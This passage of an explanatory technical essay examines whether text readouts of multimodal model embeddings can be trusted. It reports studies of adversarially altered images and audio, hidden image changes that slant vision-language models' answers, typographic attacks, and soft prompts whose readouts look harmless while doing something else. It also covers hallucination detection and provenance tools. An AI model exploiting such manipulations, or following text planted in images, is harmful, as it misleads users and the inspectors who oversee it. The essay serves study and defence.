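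An image generator can also add details that the hidden state doesn't contain. It has to give the elephant a pose, a size and a background, much as a caption decoder adds details to complete a sentence. Features that recur when the generator starts from different random noise are more likely to come from the hidden state, but they may also reflect how the generator usually draws elephants.

Braun and colleagues recovered concepts that were missing from the text but had ordinary names, and the judges identified them by choosing from a list. A stricter test, using content that has no name, would apply the method to the image tokens of a squiggle and check whether the model draws the same squiggle.

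## Can a manipulated image or sound mislead the readout?

A change to a picture too slight for people to notice can move its embedding next to unrelated text. A hidden change can also slant a model's answers while the model still recognises what the picture shows. The simplest manipulation is to place a visible note beside an object, since the word on the note can outweigh the object. Researchers have tested nearest-word readouts directly on misplaced embeddings and on visible writing, but have barely tested them on hidden changes that slant a model's answers.

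### An embedding next to the wrong words

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) studied ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that each place text, images and sound in one space. They altered photographs and recordings to match randomly chosen labels, then checked which label lay closest to each altered version. The altered versions still looked or sounded much like the originals.

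| Input and model | Cosine of an unaltered input with its own label | Cosine of an altered input with the chosen label | Chosen label ranked first, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ImageBind | 0.29 | 0.96 | 100 |
| Photographs, AudioCLIP | 0.14 | 0.78 | 100 |
| Recordings, ImageBind | 0.11 | 0.78 | 100 |
| Recordings, AudioCLIP | not reported | 0.40 | 99 |

ImageBind returned the attacker's label for altered inputs more reliably than it returned the right label for unaltered ones. It ranked the right label first for 67 per cent of the unaltered photographs and 23 per cent of the unaltered recordings. With photographs, even the smallest change tested (one step out of 255 in a pixel's value) made it return the attacker's label 93 per cent of the time.

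In these cases, the readout describes the embedding accurately, but the embedding no longer represents the picture. The average cosine between a photograph and the chosen label rose from 0.09 before the change to 0.96 after it, which reduced the angle from about 85 degrees to about 17. If these averages are typical, the altered embedding must be at least 68 degrees from the original, a cosine of at most about 0.37. Two photographs that look almost identical to a person can therefore have less similar embeddings than two unrelated photographs usually do in CLIP.

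The label wouldn't alert an inspector, because it is an ordinary word. A cosine of 0.96 might, since it is far above what natural pairs reach. But Tingwei Zhang and colleagues also altered photographs without access to ImageBind's internal workings. These photographs had an average cosine of only 0.26 with the chosen label, slightly below the figure for natural pairs, and still misled label matching 98 per cent of the time. A check for unusually high cosines would miss most of them.

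A longer description doesn't help against manipulation if it comes from the same embedding. In one experiment, a language model described thermal images from their ImageBind embeddings. About two-thirds of its descriptions of altered images mentioned something unsafe, while none of its descriptions of the original images did.

### Ordinary words, altered answers

A manipulation can also leave the subject of a picture recognisable. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made hidden changes to 15 pictures to influence how three vision-language models answered questions about them. In one example, LLaVA described the same chart of a share price favourably or unfavourably depending on the hidden change.

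The effect of the manipulated pictures varied widely. MiniGPT-4's answers showed a Republican slant 45 per cent of the time with manipulated pictures, compared with none with clean pictures and 22 per cent with a written instruction to answer that way. LLaVA answered in French 31 per cent of the time with manipulated pictures, compared with only 8 per cent with a written request for French. But LLaVA's share of negative answers rose only from 3 to 5 per cent.

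The models could still identify most of the altered pictures. When asked whether the correct label described the image, LLaVA answered yes for 96 per cent of the altered pictures and 100 per cent of the clean ones. ChatGPT rated about 96 per cent of the answers as relevant to the picture and the question. A nearest-word readout might therefore still return "chart" and "price" and give an inspector no reason for concern. This is an inference, because the team didn't apply a lens.

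Altering a picture changed its embeddings considerably. In MiniGPT-4, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a clean picture and its altered version was 0.58, hardly more than the 0.54 between unrelated pictures. In LLaVA, the averages were 0.34 and 0.23. Much of the change may therefore lie in directions that a short list of object names doesn't express.

### A logit lens on altered pictures

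Few studies have tested lenses on manipulated inputs. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their study as the first to apply the logit lens to deliberately altered image tokens. They altered 200 COCO photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe a coconut, and the word "coconut" appeared in the model's description of 38 of them. The table compares the word's rank among the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary for those 38 pictures with its rank for 50 of the 153 pictures that the team classed as resistant.

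| Pictures | Adapter output, clean | Adapter output, altered | Last layer, clean | Last layer, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote "coconut" | 14,438 | 8,714 | 18,978 | 15,224 |
| Resistant | 12,190 | 8,571 | 18,207 | 19,787 |

Someone reading the top ten words would be unlikely to see "coconut" in either group, unless it ranked far higher at a few positions than these figures suggest. Even the word's exact rank at the adapter's output wouldn't show which pictures had changed the model's answer, because the two groups' ranks were nearly equal there and diverged only in the language model. An inspector would also need to know which word to look for and have the clean picture for comparison.

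Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder is affected about equally in all pictures and that the language model determines the outcome. Their evidence is mixed. The word rose by 5,724 places in the first group but only 3,619 in the second. A probe on the adapter's output also separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.86, though the team warns that the groups' definition partly depends on the same vectors.

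Once the model had written "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th as the next word for all 200 pictures, clean or altered. This looks like a measurement error, though the team calls it an architectural constant. A model that uses the picture should rank "coconut" differently for a bowl of fruit and a train, so the calculation may have left the picture out. The study also covers only one model and one target word, and it has no intervention to show that the language model's layers cause the difference.

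*An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) examines images altered to make models write at great length. Most of the image vectors moved closer to the embeddings of a particular hidden text. A vector can move towards a word without that word becoming its nearest neighbour, so this doesn't establish that a lens would return the hidden text.

### When nearest words bear no relation to the effect

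Research on continuous prompts gives a more general reason to doubt the readout. A continuous prompt, or soft prompt, is a short sequence of learned vectors placed before a language model's input to make the model perform a task. Like visual tokens, these vectors don't have to match any row of the embedding matrix.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, proposed that such a prompt can have almost any text as its readout. Let $\ell(p)$ be the error of prompt $p$ on a task and $p^*$ the best prompt of the same length. Their hypothesis is that for any text $T$ of that length, there is a prompt $\tilde p$ whose nearest words are $T$ and for which

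$$|\ell(\tilde p)-\ell(p^*)|<\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is small.

Researchers tested whether a prompt for GPT-2 could perform one task while its nearest words matched an unrelated text. They used five classification tasks and 62 unrelated texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. For judging film reviews, the nearest words matched the unrelated text with an average overlap score of 98 out of 100, while accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent. The nearest words of one prompt that sorted news stories by topic formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Those of another prompt, which judged reviews, formed a line of computer code.

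A readout that correctly described the task was no better as evidence, because making the nearest words match a true description lowered accuracy by about 1.6 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent for unrelated text. The effect was weaker for very short prompts, and with four tokens the overlap score stayed below 60. It was stronger in larger models, with the loss of accuracy falling from 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent in the largest.

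Many vectors share the same nearest word, and later layers can magnify the differences between them. Suppose "dog" is at (1, 0) and "grass" at (0, 1). The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) both read out as "dog", and the cosine between them is 0.98. If the next layer multiplies the second number by 50, they become (1, 5) and (1, −5), with a cosine of −0.92, and the model can then treat them very differently.

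Khashabi and colleagues warn that a readout that looks harmless could give a false sense of security. For example, a company might offer a prompt for ranking job applications whose nearest words describe a fair procedure, even though the prompt discriminates against a minority. It is only an inference that images pose the same danger. The researchers could set their vectors freely, but a picture reaches the language model only through an encoder and adapter, which may be unable to produce the necessary vectors.

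Continuous prompts that nobody has trained to resemble a chosen text usually have meaningless readouts. *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) found that these prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing them directly with words may mislead. For images, distance from all words would be a poor warning sign of manipulation, because harmless visual tokens can be just as far away. In GLM-5.2, harmless visual tokens were hardly closer to words than random vectors were.

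Other kinds of text readout can work better than listing the nearest words. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) copied a continuous prompt's hidden states into a second run in which the model was writing descriptions of tasks. The model often described the prompt's task correctly, and the descriptions improved as the prompt's accuracy did. When a description contained words linked to known biases in the training data, the model's predictions tended to be biased.

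How well a model can explain a prompt depends partly on how the prompt was trained. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) reports a prompt that made Gemma 3 4B answer concisely. The words nearest to its vectors included "London" and unrelated words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with cosines around 0.09. The model gave muddled answers when asked what the prompt meant. After training that placed the vectors inside sentences such as "Be ___", it answered "Be concise." An attacker has no reason to make a prompt this easy to explain, and neither study tested altered images or prompts built to deceive.

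### Writing that outweighs the object

Adding visible writing to an image can mislead a model, and doing so requires no special knowledge of that model. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes how misleading words in a picture can determine CLIP's choice of label. When the word "iPod" was repeated across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent.

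In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing in an image can mislead a model. They used 1,162 photographs of objects beside a handwritten note, such as a clock with a note that said "taxi". Each model chose between the object's name and the word on the note. For comparison, the team also tested the models on the same photographs with the writing covered in the colour of the note. Across 99 models with a shared embedding space, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table shows results for two of these models and several that generate text.

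| Model | Writing covered, per cent correct | Writing visible, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large, 336-pixel version) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| SigLIP (base) | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

When a picture of one object contained the written name of another, the CLIP model chose the written word about twice as often as the object. Label matching is a nearest-word readout, so this is a direct test for whole-image embeddings. An inspector who saw only "taxi" could not tell that the picture showed a clock.

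Both LLaVA models in the table use that CLIP model as their encoder, yet the larger one named the object 85 per cent of the time. The patch vectors must therefore retain much more about the object than CLIP's nearest label reflects. A readout of each patch might return "taxi" on the note and "clock" beside it, which would alert an inspector. Krojer and colleagues found that LatentLens can return written words from pictures of text, but they didn't test pictures where the writing contradicts an object.

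More recent studies show that writing in images still influences newer models. *QuISE* (2026) changed the misleading text in 600 combinations of picture and question for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. Some changes affected only the text's appearance, such as blurring it or using a different font, while others altered or removed its meaning. The study identifies the words' meaning as the main cause of the errors. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found that added text could change the verdicts of GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5 and other models on whether an image was real. Misleading text caused more errors than random text, and letting the models reason first made the problem worse in 42 of 48 comparisons. Neither study's result comes from a lens, so the results show that the models are vulnerable but not what a readout would contain.

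### Training encoders to resist small changes

Training encoders so that small changes to an input produce only small changes in its embedding would directly address misplaced embeddings, but it requires a definition of "small". Tingwei Zhang and colleagues argue that no single limit on the size of a change would work. They give examples where a larger change to the pixels leaves a picture's meaning intact and a smaller one alters it. A strict guarantee could therefore either still allow manipulation or force the encoder to treat different pictures as the same.

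Robust training can also reduce accuracy. Earlier research the team cites found accuracy drops on simple image datasets such as CIFAR-10. The team expects larger drops for encoders that handle several modalities, where training data is sparser, but it didn't train such an encoder to test this.

Arokiaraj and colleagues doubt that protecting the encoder is enough, because they think the language model determines whether a manipulation succeeds. They used an ordinary encoder, so their results don't test this. If a robust encoder kept the altered picture's vectors close to those of the original, the language model would receive much less misleading information.

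Making an encoder resistant to small changes wouldn't stop writing in an image from misleading it, because writing is a large and visible change. The choice of training data may help more. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one encoder design trained on different datasets, and the versions' accuracy on the photographs with notes ranged from 68 to 92 per cent.

### Checking against an independent description

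Another defense is to check whether the readout stays much the same after harmless changes, such as compressing or flipping the picture. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its changed copies was 0.88 for unaltered photographs and 0.37 for manipulated ones. But it was 0.78 for pictures that Tingwei Zhang and colleagues had manipulated to withstand compression, which is close enough to the normal range to make detection unreliable.

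The same check is less consistent for pictures altered to influence a model's answers. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, the cosine fell from 0.86 for clean pictures to 0.61 for altered ones in MiniGPT-4, but only from 0.45 to 0.40 in LLaVA, where the two groups overlapped.

A description from a different model may be stronger evidence. The ImageBind experiments tested this, although they had a different purpose. A separate image classifier gave the original label to 85 per cent of a set of photographs before manipulation and 77 per cent afterwards, and it never assigned the attacker's label. Comparing its labels with ImageBind's would have exposed most of the manipulations.

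Checking the readout against a second model helps only if that model differs enough from the first. Photographs altered to mislead one version of CLIP also misled ImageBind, which builds on a similar encoder, 100 per cent of the time, but almost never misled AudioCLIP, which builds on another design. When the same photographs were altered to mislead both designs, they misled ImageBind 100 per cent of the time and AudioCLIP 90 per cent. So even encoders of different designs can agree because someone has misled both.

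Two models might agree that the share-price picture shows a chart and differ only on whether the chart looks promising. Comparing object names would miss this manipulation, so the inspector would need to ask both models whether the chart looks promising. To catch misleading writing in a picture, the inspector could check whether the readout's top word also appears there as text. This would explain why "taxi" ranked first, but a picture of a real taxi with a "taxi" sign on its roof would trigger the same warning.

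Disagreement doesn't prove manipulation either. ImageBind chose the wrong label for 33 per cent of the unaltered photographs. If one picture in 1,000 were manipulated and the second description were always right, comparing labels would flag about 330 ordinary pictures along with the manipulated one.

There is even less evidence about these checks for sound. The tests with changed copies used only images, and *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* leaves audio to future work. A transcript from a separate speech recogniser could independently check spoken words, but it wouldn't reveal whether someone had moved the embedding of a dog's bark next to "orchestra".

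## Can readouts label content or show where it came from?

Readouts are already widely used for labelling and searching, and they can help somewhat in checking whether a model's description of a picture is accurate. They can't establish provenance, which is the record of where a file came from, who or what made it and how it was changed.

### Tagging and search

A tagging system can use CLIP's label matching to give each picture its best-fitting labels. A search system stores an embedding for every picture, embeds the user's query as text and returns the closest pictures. A new label or query needs only one run of the text encoder.

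When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, they gave it images from surveillance cameras and a choice of captions, and it picked the right one 91.8 per cent of the time. They then added a caption that was nearly right, such as one with a red car instead of a white one. Accuracy fell to 51.1 per cent, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption 40.7 per cent of the time. Other errors stayed at 8.2 per cent, so the nearly right captions account for the whole decline. A tagger that reliably recognises a car park may still be unreliable about the colour of a car.

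The candidate list can also introduce bias, perhaps without its writer noticing. In another test, Radford and colleagues used CLIP to classify photographs of faces with a list that included "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person" and several animals. CLIP gave an animal label to about 14 per cent of the pictures of Black people, compared with less than 8 per cent for every other group. It gave either an animal or a crime label to 35.0 per cent of the pictures of children aged 3 to 9. Adding "child" to the list reduced this to 4.3 per cent, but for people in their twenties the figure fell only from 16.3 to 15.0 per cent.

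Rare objects cause a different problem, because the model may have seen few examples of them. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, give the example of a bollard that LLaVA calls a traffic light. For each rare class, they learn a reference vector $w_c$ from cropped pictures and from descriptions that a language model writes. (For "stroller", these include "baby carriage" and "four-wheeled frame".) They then score each class by its best match with any patch vector $v_i$ of the picture:

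$$r_c=\max_i\ \cos(v_i,w_c)$$

The method adds the names of the highest-scoring classes to the prompt as hints. These hints and an adjustment to the visual tokens together improved recognition on two benchmarks without retraining the vision-language model. But like label matching, the method can miss objects that aren't on its list and suggest objects that aren't in the image.

### Choosing what the next model learns from

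Many models learn from pictures that were selected using the same similarity score. When Schuhmann and colleagues assembled LAION-400M from the web in 2021, they kept an image and its text only if their CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. For the larger LAION-5B, the threshold was 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for other languages, and this step removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion pairs.

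Because of the modality gap, a threshold of 0.3 is stricter than it looks, and it is meaningful only for the encoder it was set for. A team that switched encoders and kept the threshold might discard nearly everything or nearly nothing.

High similarity between an image and its caption doesn't guarantee a useful picture either. Maini and colleagues reported in *T-MARS* (2023) that nearly 40 per cent of LAION's images contain writing that overlaps considerably with the caption. Since CLIP responds strongly to written words, an image of the words "red running shoes" can pass a similarity filter without showing a shoe. To prevent this, they cover the writing before computing the similarity.

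Filtering can also exclude some people more than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong et al., 2024) audited the CLIP filter in DataComp, a benchmark for building image-text datasets, and found that the filter was more likely to exclude data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men. Such a filter favours pairs that the existing encoder matches well. If the encoder matches bollards badly, the next model will be trained on fewer examples of them, and the finished dataset may show no sign of this.

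### Checking a model's words against the image

A vision-language model may mention an object that isn't in the picture, which researchers call a hallucination. A readout of the image tokens might help detect this. If the caption mentions a fork but no image token gives "fork" a high probability, the word may have come from a learned association between forks and dinner tables.

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, turned this idea into a score. They apply the logit lens to every image position $i$ after every layer $l$ and take the highest probability of the object's name $o$:

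$$c_o=\max_{l,i}\ p_l(o\mid i)$$

They call $c_o$ the model's internal confidence in the object. On 5,000 COCO photographs, it was generally higher for objects that were present than for absent ones. They then used it to classify the objects in captions by two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, as real or hallucinated. The baseline was the probability that the model had assigned to the object's word when writing the caption. Using $c_o$ instead improved mean average precision, which measures how well real objects rank above hallucinated ones, by 22.45 per cent for LLaVA and 47.17 per cent for InstructBLIP.

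Jiang and colleagues also tried to remove the hallucinations. Let $k$ be the hidden state of an image token and $t$ the hidden state of the object's name in text. If their dot product is positive, the edit is

$$k'=k-\alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

Suppose $k$ is (3, 4) and $t$ is (1, 0). With $\alpha=1$, the result is (0, 4), which has no component in the direction of the object's name. The team used $\alpha=3.5$ for LLaVA, which gives (−7.5, 4). This goes well beyond removing that component and pushes the token away from the word.

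When the team edited one object at a time, LLaVA stopped mentioning 86.0 per cent of the hallucinated objects but only 6.9 per cent of the real ones. They infer that hallucinated objects are represented more weakly in the image tokens. Part of the difference may instead arise because hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, and an edit that changes the early wording could make the model drop later words regardless of the edit's direction. Testing edits in unrelated directions would show how large this effect is.

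In practice nobody knows in advance which objects are hallucinated, so the team also used the lens to choose them. With the text generated in the same way, the edit reduced the number of hallucinated objects across 500 photographs from 583 to 444 for LLaVA and from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP. The advantage over OPERA, an earlier method that changes how the model picks its words, was smaller, since OPERA left 462 and 472 respectively.

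### Whose hair is green?

Internal confidence can show that something green is in the picture, but not that the green belongs to what the question is about. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model wrongly answers "Green" to a question about someone's hair. The person's jacket is green, so the logit lens supports the answer.

ContextualLens averages the hidden states of the tokens in the model's answer at one middle layer, calculates the cosine between this average and each image patch at another layer, and takes the highest value. Because hidden states depend on context, "green" in an answer about hair may have a different hidden state from "green" in an answer about a jacket, so the two can match different patches. LatentLens also relies on this context dependence, but it draws its words from a stored collection of phrases instead of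 the model's answer.

Phukan and colleagues tested the methods on questions from several categories, with 250 test examples in each. The table shows the average precision for Qwen2-VL-7B. Random scores are high because the model got most of the answers right.

| Kind of question | Random | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, mostly colour | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
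| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Spatial relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Written text | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Counting | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

The logit lens was close to random on attributes, comparisons and spatial relations. ContextualLens did much better on attributes and comparisons, but for relations it barely improved on the output probability, which requires no access to the hidden states. With a second model, InternLM-XComposer2, ContextualLens clearly beat the output probability only on comparisons and did worse on counting, written text and questions about the environment. The team chose the two layers using labelled examples. When they excluded the category under test from those examples, the results for InternLM-XComposer2 changed little, except on written text.

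The method fails at counting because no single patch looks like a number. For one question about how many people were in a picture, the answers "3" and "2" scored 0.891 and 0.892.

Phukan and colleagues also use the comparison to show readers where the evidence for an answer is. They average the hidden states inside every possible rectangle of patches and choose the rectangle whose average has the highest cosine with the answer. A grid of 24 by 24 patches contains 90,000 rectangles. On two datasets of questions with marked evidence, the chosen rectangles were often more precise than a map made patch by patch, though they missed more of the relevant area. This suits someone checking an answer, since a box around one line of a bank cheque is enough to show where to look.

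### A check that never looks at the picture

Both methods look weaker when compared with a very simple alternative. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored each object only by how late its name appears in the caption, treating later mentions as more likely to be false. The table shows the AUC in per cent (guessing would score 50) on captions of 5,000 COCO photographs.

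| Model | Output probability | Logit lens (Jiang) | ContextualLens | Position in caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.4 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.2 | 74.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 81.1 | 88.1 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.5 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 73.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.3 | 77.1 | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.4 | 69.8 | 53.9 | 72.2 |

Position beat ContextualLens in every model and beat Jiang and colleagues' score in all but one, where the difference was 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that models describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later.

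The results also cast doubt on the size of the original improvement. Jiang and colleagues reported that their score raised the AUC by 44.68 per cent for LLaVA and 50.10 per cent for InstructBLIP. An AUC can't exceed 1, so even if these are relative increases, their output-probability baseline scored at most 0.69 and 0.67. Chen and colleagues' baseline scored 0.72 and 0.81 on the same models, and the lens improved on it by only six or seven points. The difference may arise because Jiang and colleagues took the highest probability among the tokens of an object's name, while Chen and colleagues used the probability of the first token. The highest probability may be a poorer guide to whether an object exists, because the second half of a word is often nearly certain once the model has written the first half, even if the object isn't there.

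A method can score well without using the image. To test for this, Chen and colleagues replaced each photograph with a plain grey picture but kept the caption and its labels. A method that depends on the image should then do no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues' score passed this test on LLaVA-1.5-13B, and ContextualLens came close. Two attention-based methods kept most of their accuracy, which suggests that they largely measured position.

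The lens-based methods also held up better when the team asked the model to describe the least obvious objects first. Hallucinations then came earlier, position lost its advantage as a way to detect them, and the two attention methods fell to near chance. Adding Jiang and colleagues' score to a classifier that already used position, attention and similarity raised a measure of how well it found hallucinations from 0.61 to 0.66. The lens therefore adds some information that the other signals lack, even though it is a mediocre detector by itself.

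Chen and colleagues also separated hallucinations that persisted with the grey picture from those that depended on the photograph. Methods that read hidden states or attention clearly beat those based on output probabilities on the first kind. They had no consistent advantage on the second, as one would expect if the image tokens themselves are misleading. If the encoder represents a bollard much like a traffic light, the lens may return "traffic light" and appear to confirm the caption. Agreement between a readout and a caption shows that the image tokens support the word, but not that the object is there.

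*Same Attention, Different Truths*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2026, combines the logit lens with attention. It found that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong attention in the middle and late layers, so attention alone can't distinguish them. When the study applied the logit lens to the regions with the most attention, only those for real objects decoded to the object's name. Masking a confusing region removed some of the hallucinated objects. Others persisted, apparently because the model predicted them from the rest of the scene.

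Scores that summarise the whole picture can miss hallucinated objects. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Global Scores* that a hallucinated word may match many patches of the image weakly, and these matches can add up to a high overall score. If the picture really contains a fork, the word "fork" should match a few neighbouring patches strongly.

### Training the patches to match their words

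Instead of accepting whatever the lens finds, a developer can train the model so that the lens works better. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* adds a second objective to the usual training on answers. For an object's name $v$, let $P$ be all the visual tokens and $P'$ those inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The extra loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s\in P'}-\log p(v\mid s)\;+\;\frac{1}{|P\setminus P'|}\sum_{s\in P\setminus P'}-\log\bigl(1-p(v\mid s)\bigr)$$

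where $p(v\mid s)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives to the name at token $s$ after the last layer. If a patch on a cat gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3 to the first sum, and at 0.9 it adds only about 0.1. Outside the box the penalties are reversed.

The table compares the original models with versions given only the usual fine-tuning and versions also trained with the extra loss. Localisation is the percentage overlap between the region the lens marks for a described object and the object's true region. The yes-or-no scores are from POPE, a test in which the model answers whether particular objects are in a picture.

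| Model and test | Original | Usual fine-tuning | With extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, localisation | 59.4 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, localisation | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes or no | 86.2 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, yes or no | 86.8 | 90.5 | 93.9 |

Better localisation is unsurprising because the training optimises the lens's own output. The yes-or-no results matter more because they come from the model's answers. However, the extra loss also uses boxes that the usual objective doesn't, so some of the gain may come from this added location information rather than from matching patches to words. For the scores in the table, the team trained the models on the same kind of yes-or-no questions. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL only to locate objects, it scored 87.9 per cent on the yes-or-no test, compared with 86.3 after the usual fine-tuning and 86.8 before fine-tuning.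 The extra loss changed scores on general questions about images by less than half a point.

A box around a cat usually includes some carpet, and the loss trains the carpet patches to read out as "cat" too. The training may therefore sharpen object maps but make the readouts of individual patches less faithful. It also covers only the words people supplied with the boxes, so it may do little for things nobody named.

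### Why a description can't identify the maker

All these methods test whether words fit a picture, but the same words can fit pictures with different origins. Someone could photograph a dog on a beach, caption the photograph and give the caption to an image generator. "A dog on a beach" is then a correct readout of both pictures. If their embeddings are the same, every method that reads them must give the same result. If the embeddings differ slightly, a readout that lists only the nearest words loses the difference. The same problem arises with audio, since a cloned voice and the real speaker can say the same sentence and produce the same transcript.

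Some readouts contain words about style, such as "macro shot" in SpLiCE, but these words describe how a picture looks, and readers can only guess its origin from them. A readout might include "cartoon" or "3D render" for a generated picture, but people also draw cartoons and render scenes without generative AI, and generators produce convincing photographs.

### Signatures, watermarks and fingerprints

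Establishing where a file came from requires evidence that someone recorded or inserted for that purpose. One common standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Its records, which the public sees under the name Content Credentials, work roughly as follows:

1. A camera or program writes a statement about the file, for example that a certain AI system generated it.
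2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the statement.
3. It signs the statement with a secret key and attaches the result to the file.
4. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, then recalculate the hash to see whether the picture has changed.

Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, compares this record to a birth certificate. A valid signature identifies the key that signed the statement and shows that nobody has changed the file since, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture but not the attached data.

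A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes changes to pixels or to the frequencies of a recording that people can't see or hear, and a detector looks for the hidden pattern. Infostart reports that such marks remain detectable after cropping, resizing, compression or a screenshot. A much simpler scheme than SynthID shows how this is possible. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the brightness of pixel $i$ and the average, and let $w_i$ be a secret random pattern of 1s and −1s. The detector calculates

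$$s=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i x_i$$

The generator marks the picture by adding $w_i$ to each pixel, a change of one step out of 255. Since $w_i^2=1$, this raises $s$ by exactly 1. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so $s$ typically has a size of about $50/\sqrt N$ if the brightness differences are typically about 50. With a million pixels that is 0.05, and the watermark's contribution is 20 times larger. If someone crops the picture to 10,000 pixels, the typical size rises to 0.5 and the watermark's contribution is only twice as large, which is too little for a confident decision. The detector must also determine which part of the pattern the remaining pixels belong to.

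The watermark doesn't change anything a caption would mention, so a readout of the marked picture will normally be the same as a readout of the original. Only a detector with the secret pattern can find the mark.

A fingerprint is a compact summary of the original that the owner or generator calculates and stores in a registry, without adding anything to the file. Someone who later finds a copy calculates its summary and looks for a close match. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint should change little when the picture is compressed or resized. It may be an embedding, but the system can compare it with stored vectors without turning it into words.

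| Method | Where the evidence is | What a match supports | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Attached to the file | Who signed the record, and whether the file has changed since | The copy has lost its metadata |
| Watermark | In the pixels or sound | A system that uses the watermark made or changed the file | Heavy changes have damaged the pattern |
| Fingerprint | In a registry | The file is a copy of a registered item | Nobody registered the original |

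None of these methods reads an embedding as text, and no known provenance system does. A readout could help sort registry search results by subject, but the match itself would still have to come from the fingerprint, because thousands of unrelated photographs share the readout "dog, beach".

A missing mark doesn't show where a file came from, since the file may come from an old camera or a generator that adds no marks, or someone may have removed the mark.

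### Traces that survive in the embedding

Embeddings can contain evidence that a picture was generated even when captions don't. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), Ojha, Li and Lee found that an ordinary detector trained on pictures from one kind of generator tended to treat pictures from newer kinds as real. They instead classified pictures by their embeddings from CLIP's frozen image encoder. With examples from only one older generator, this method was about 26 percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar types of generator than the best earlier method.

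In *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023), Cozzolino and colleagues took real photographs with captions and generated a picture from each caption, so that both groups had the same subjects. A simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings learned to separate the two groups from a small number of examples, which shows that the embeddings contained information about origin even though the captions were the same. The classifier also worked on pictures from commercial generators, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v5 and Adobe Firefly.

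Such a detector returns a score, and its training doesn't tie that score to any word. A researcher could compare the direction it uses with CLIP's text embeddings, as SpLiCE does for whole images. If the closest phrase were "shallow focus", it might correctly describe a common feature of the generator's images and explain the score. But photographers use shallow focus too, so the phrase wouldn't prove that a particular picture was generated. Some useful traces, such as slight regularities in texture, may have no common name.

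These studies show that CLIP's embeddings can reveal that an image was generated, but the generators they tested are now about three years old. Developers have improved them since, and a pattern that identified Midjourney v5 images may be gone, so the results don't establish an error rate for the generators of late 2026. Asking a current vision-language model whether an image was generated isn't a safe substitute, because text added to the image can change its answer.

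### What European law requires

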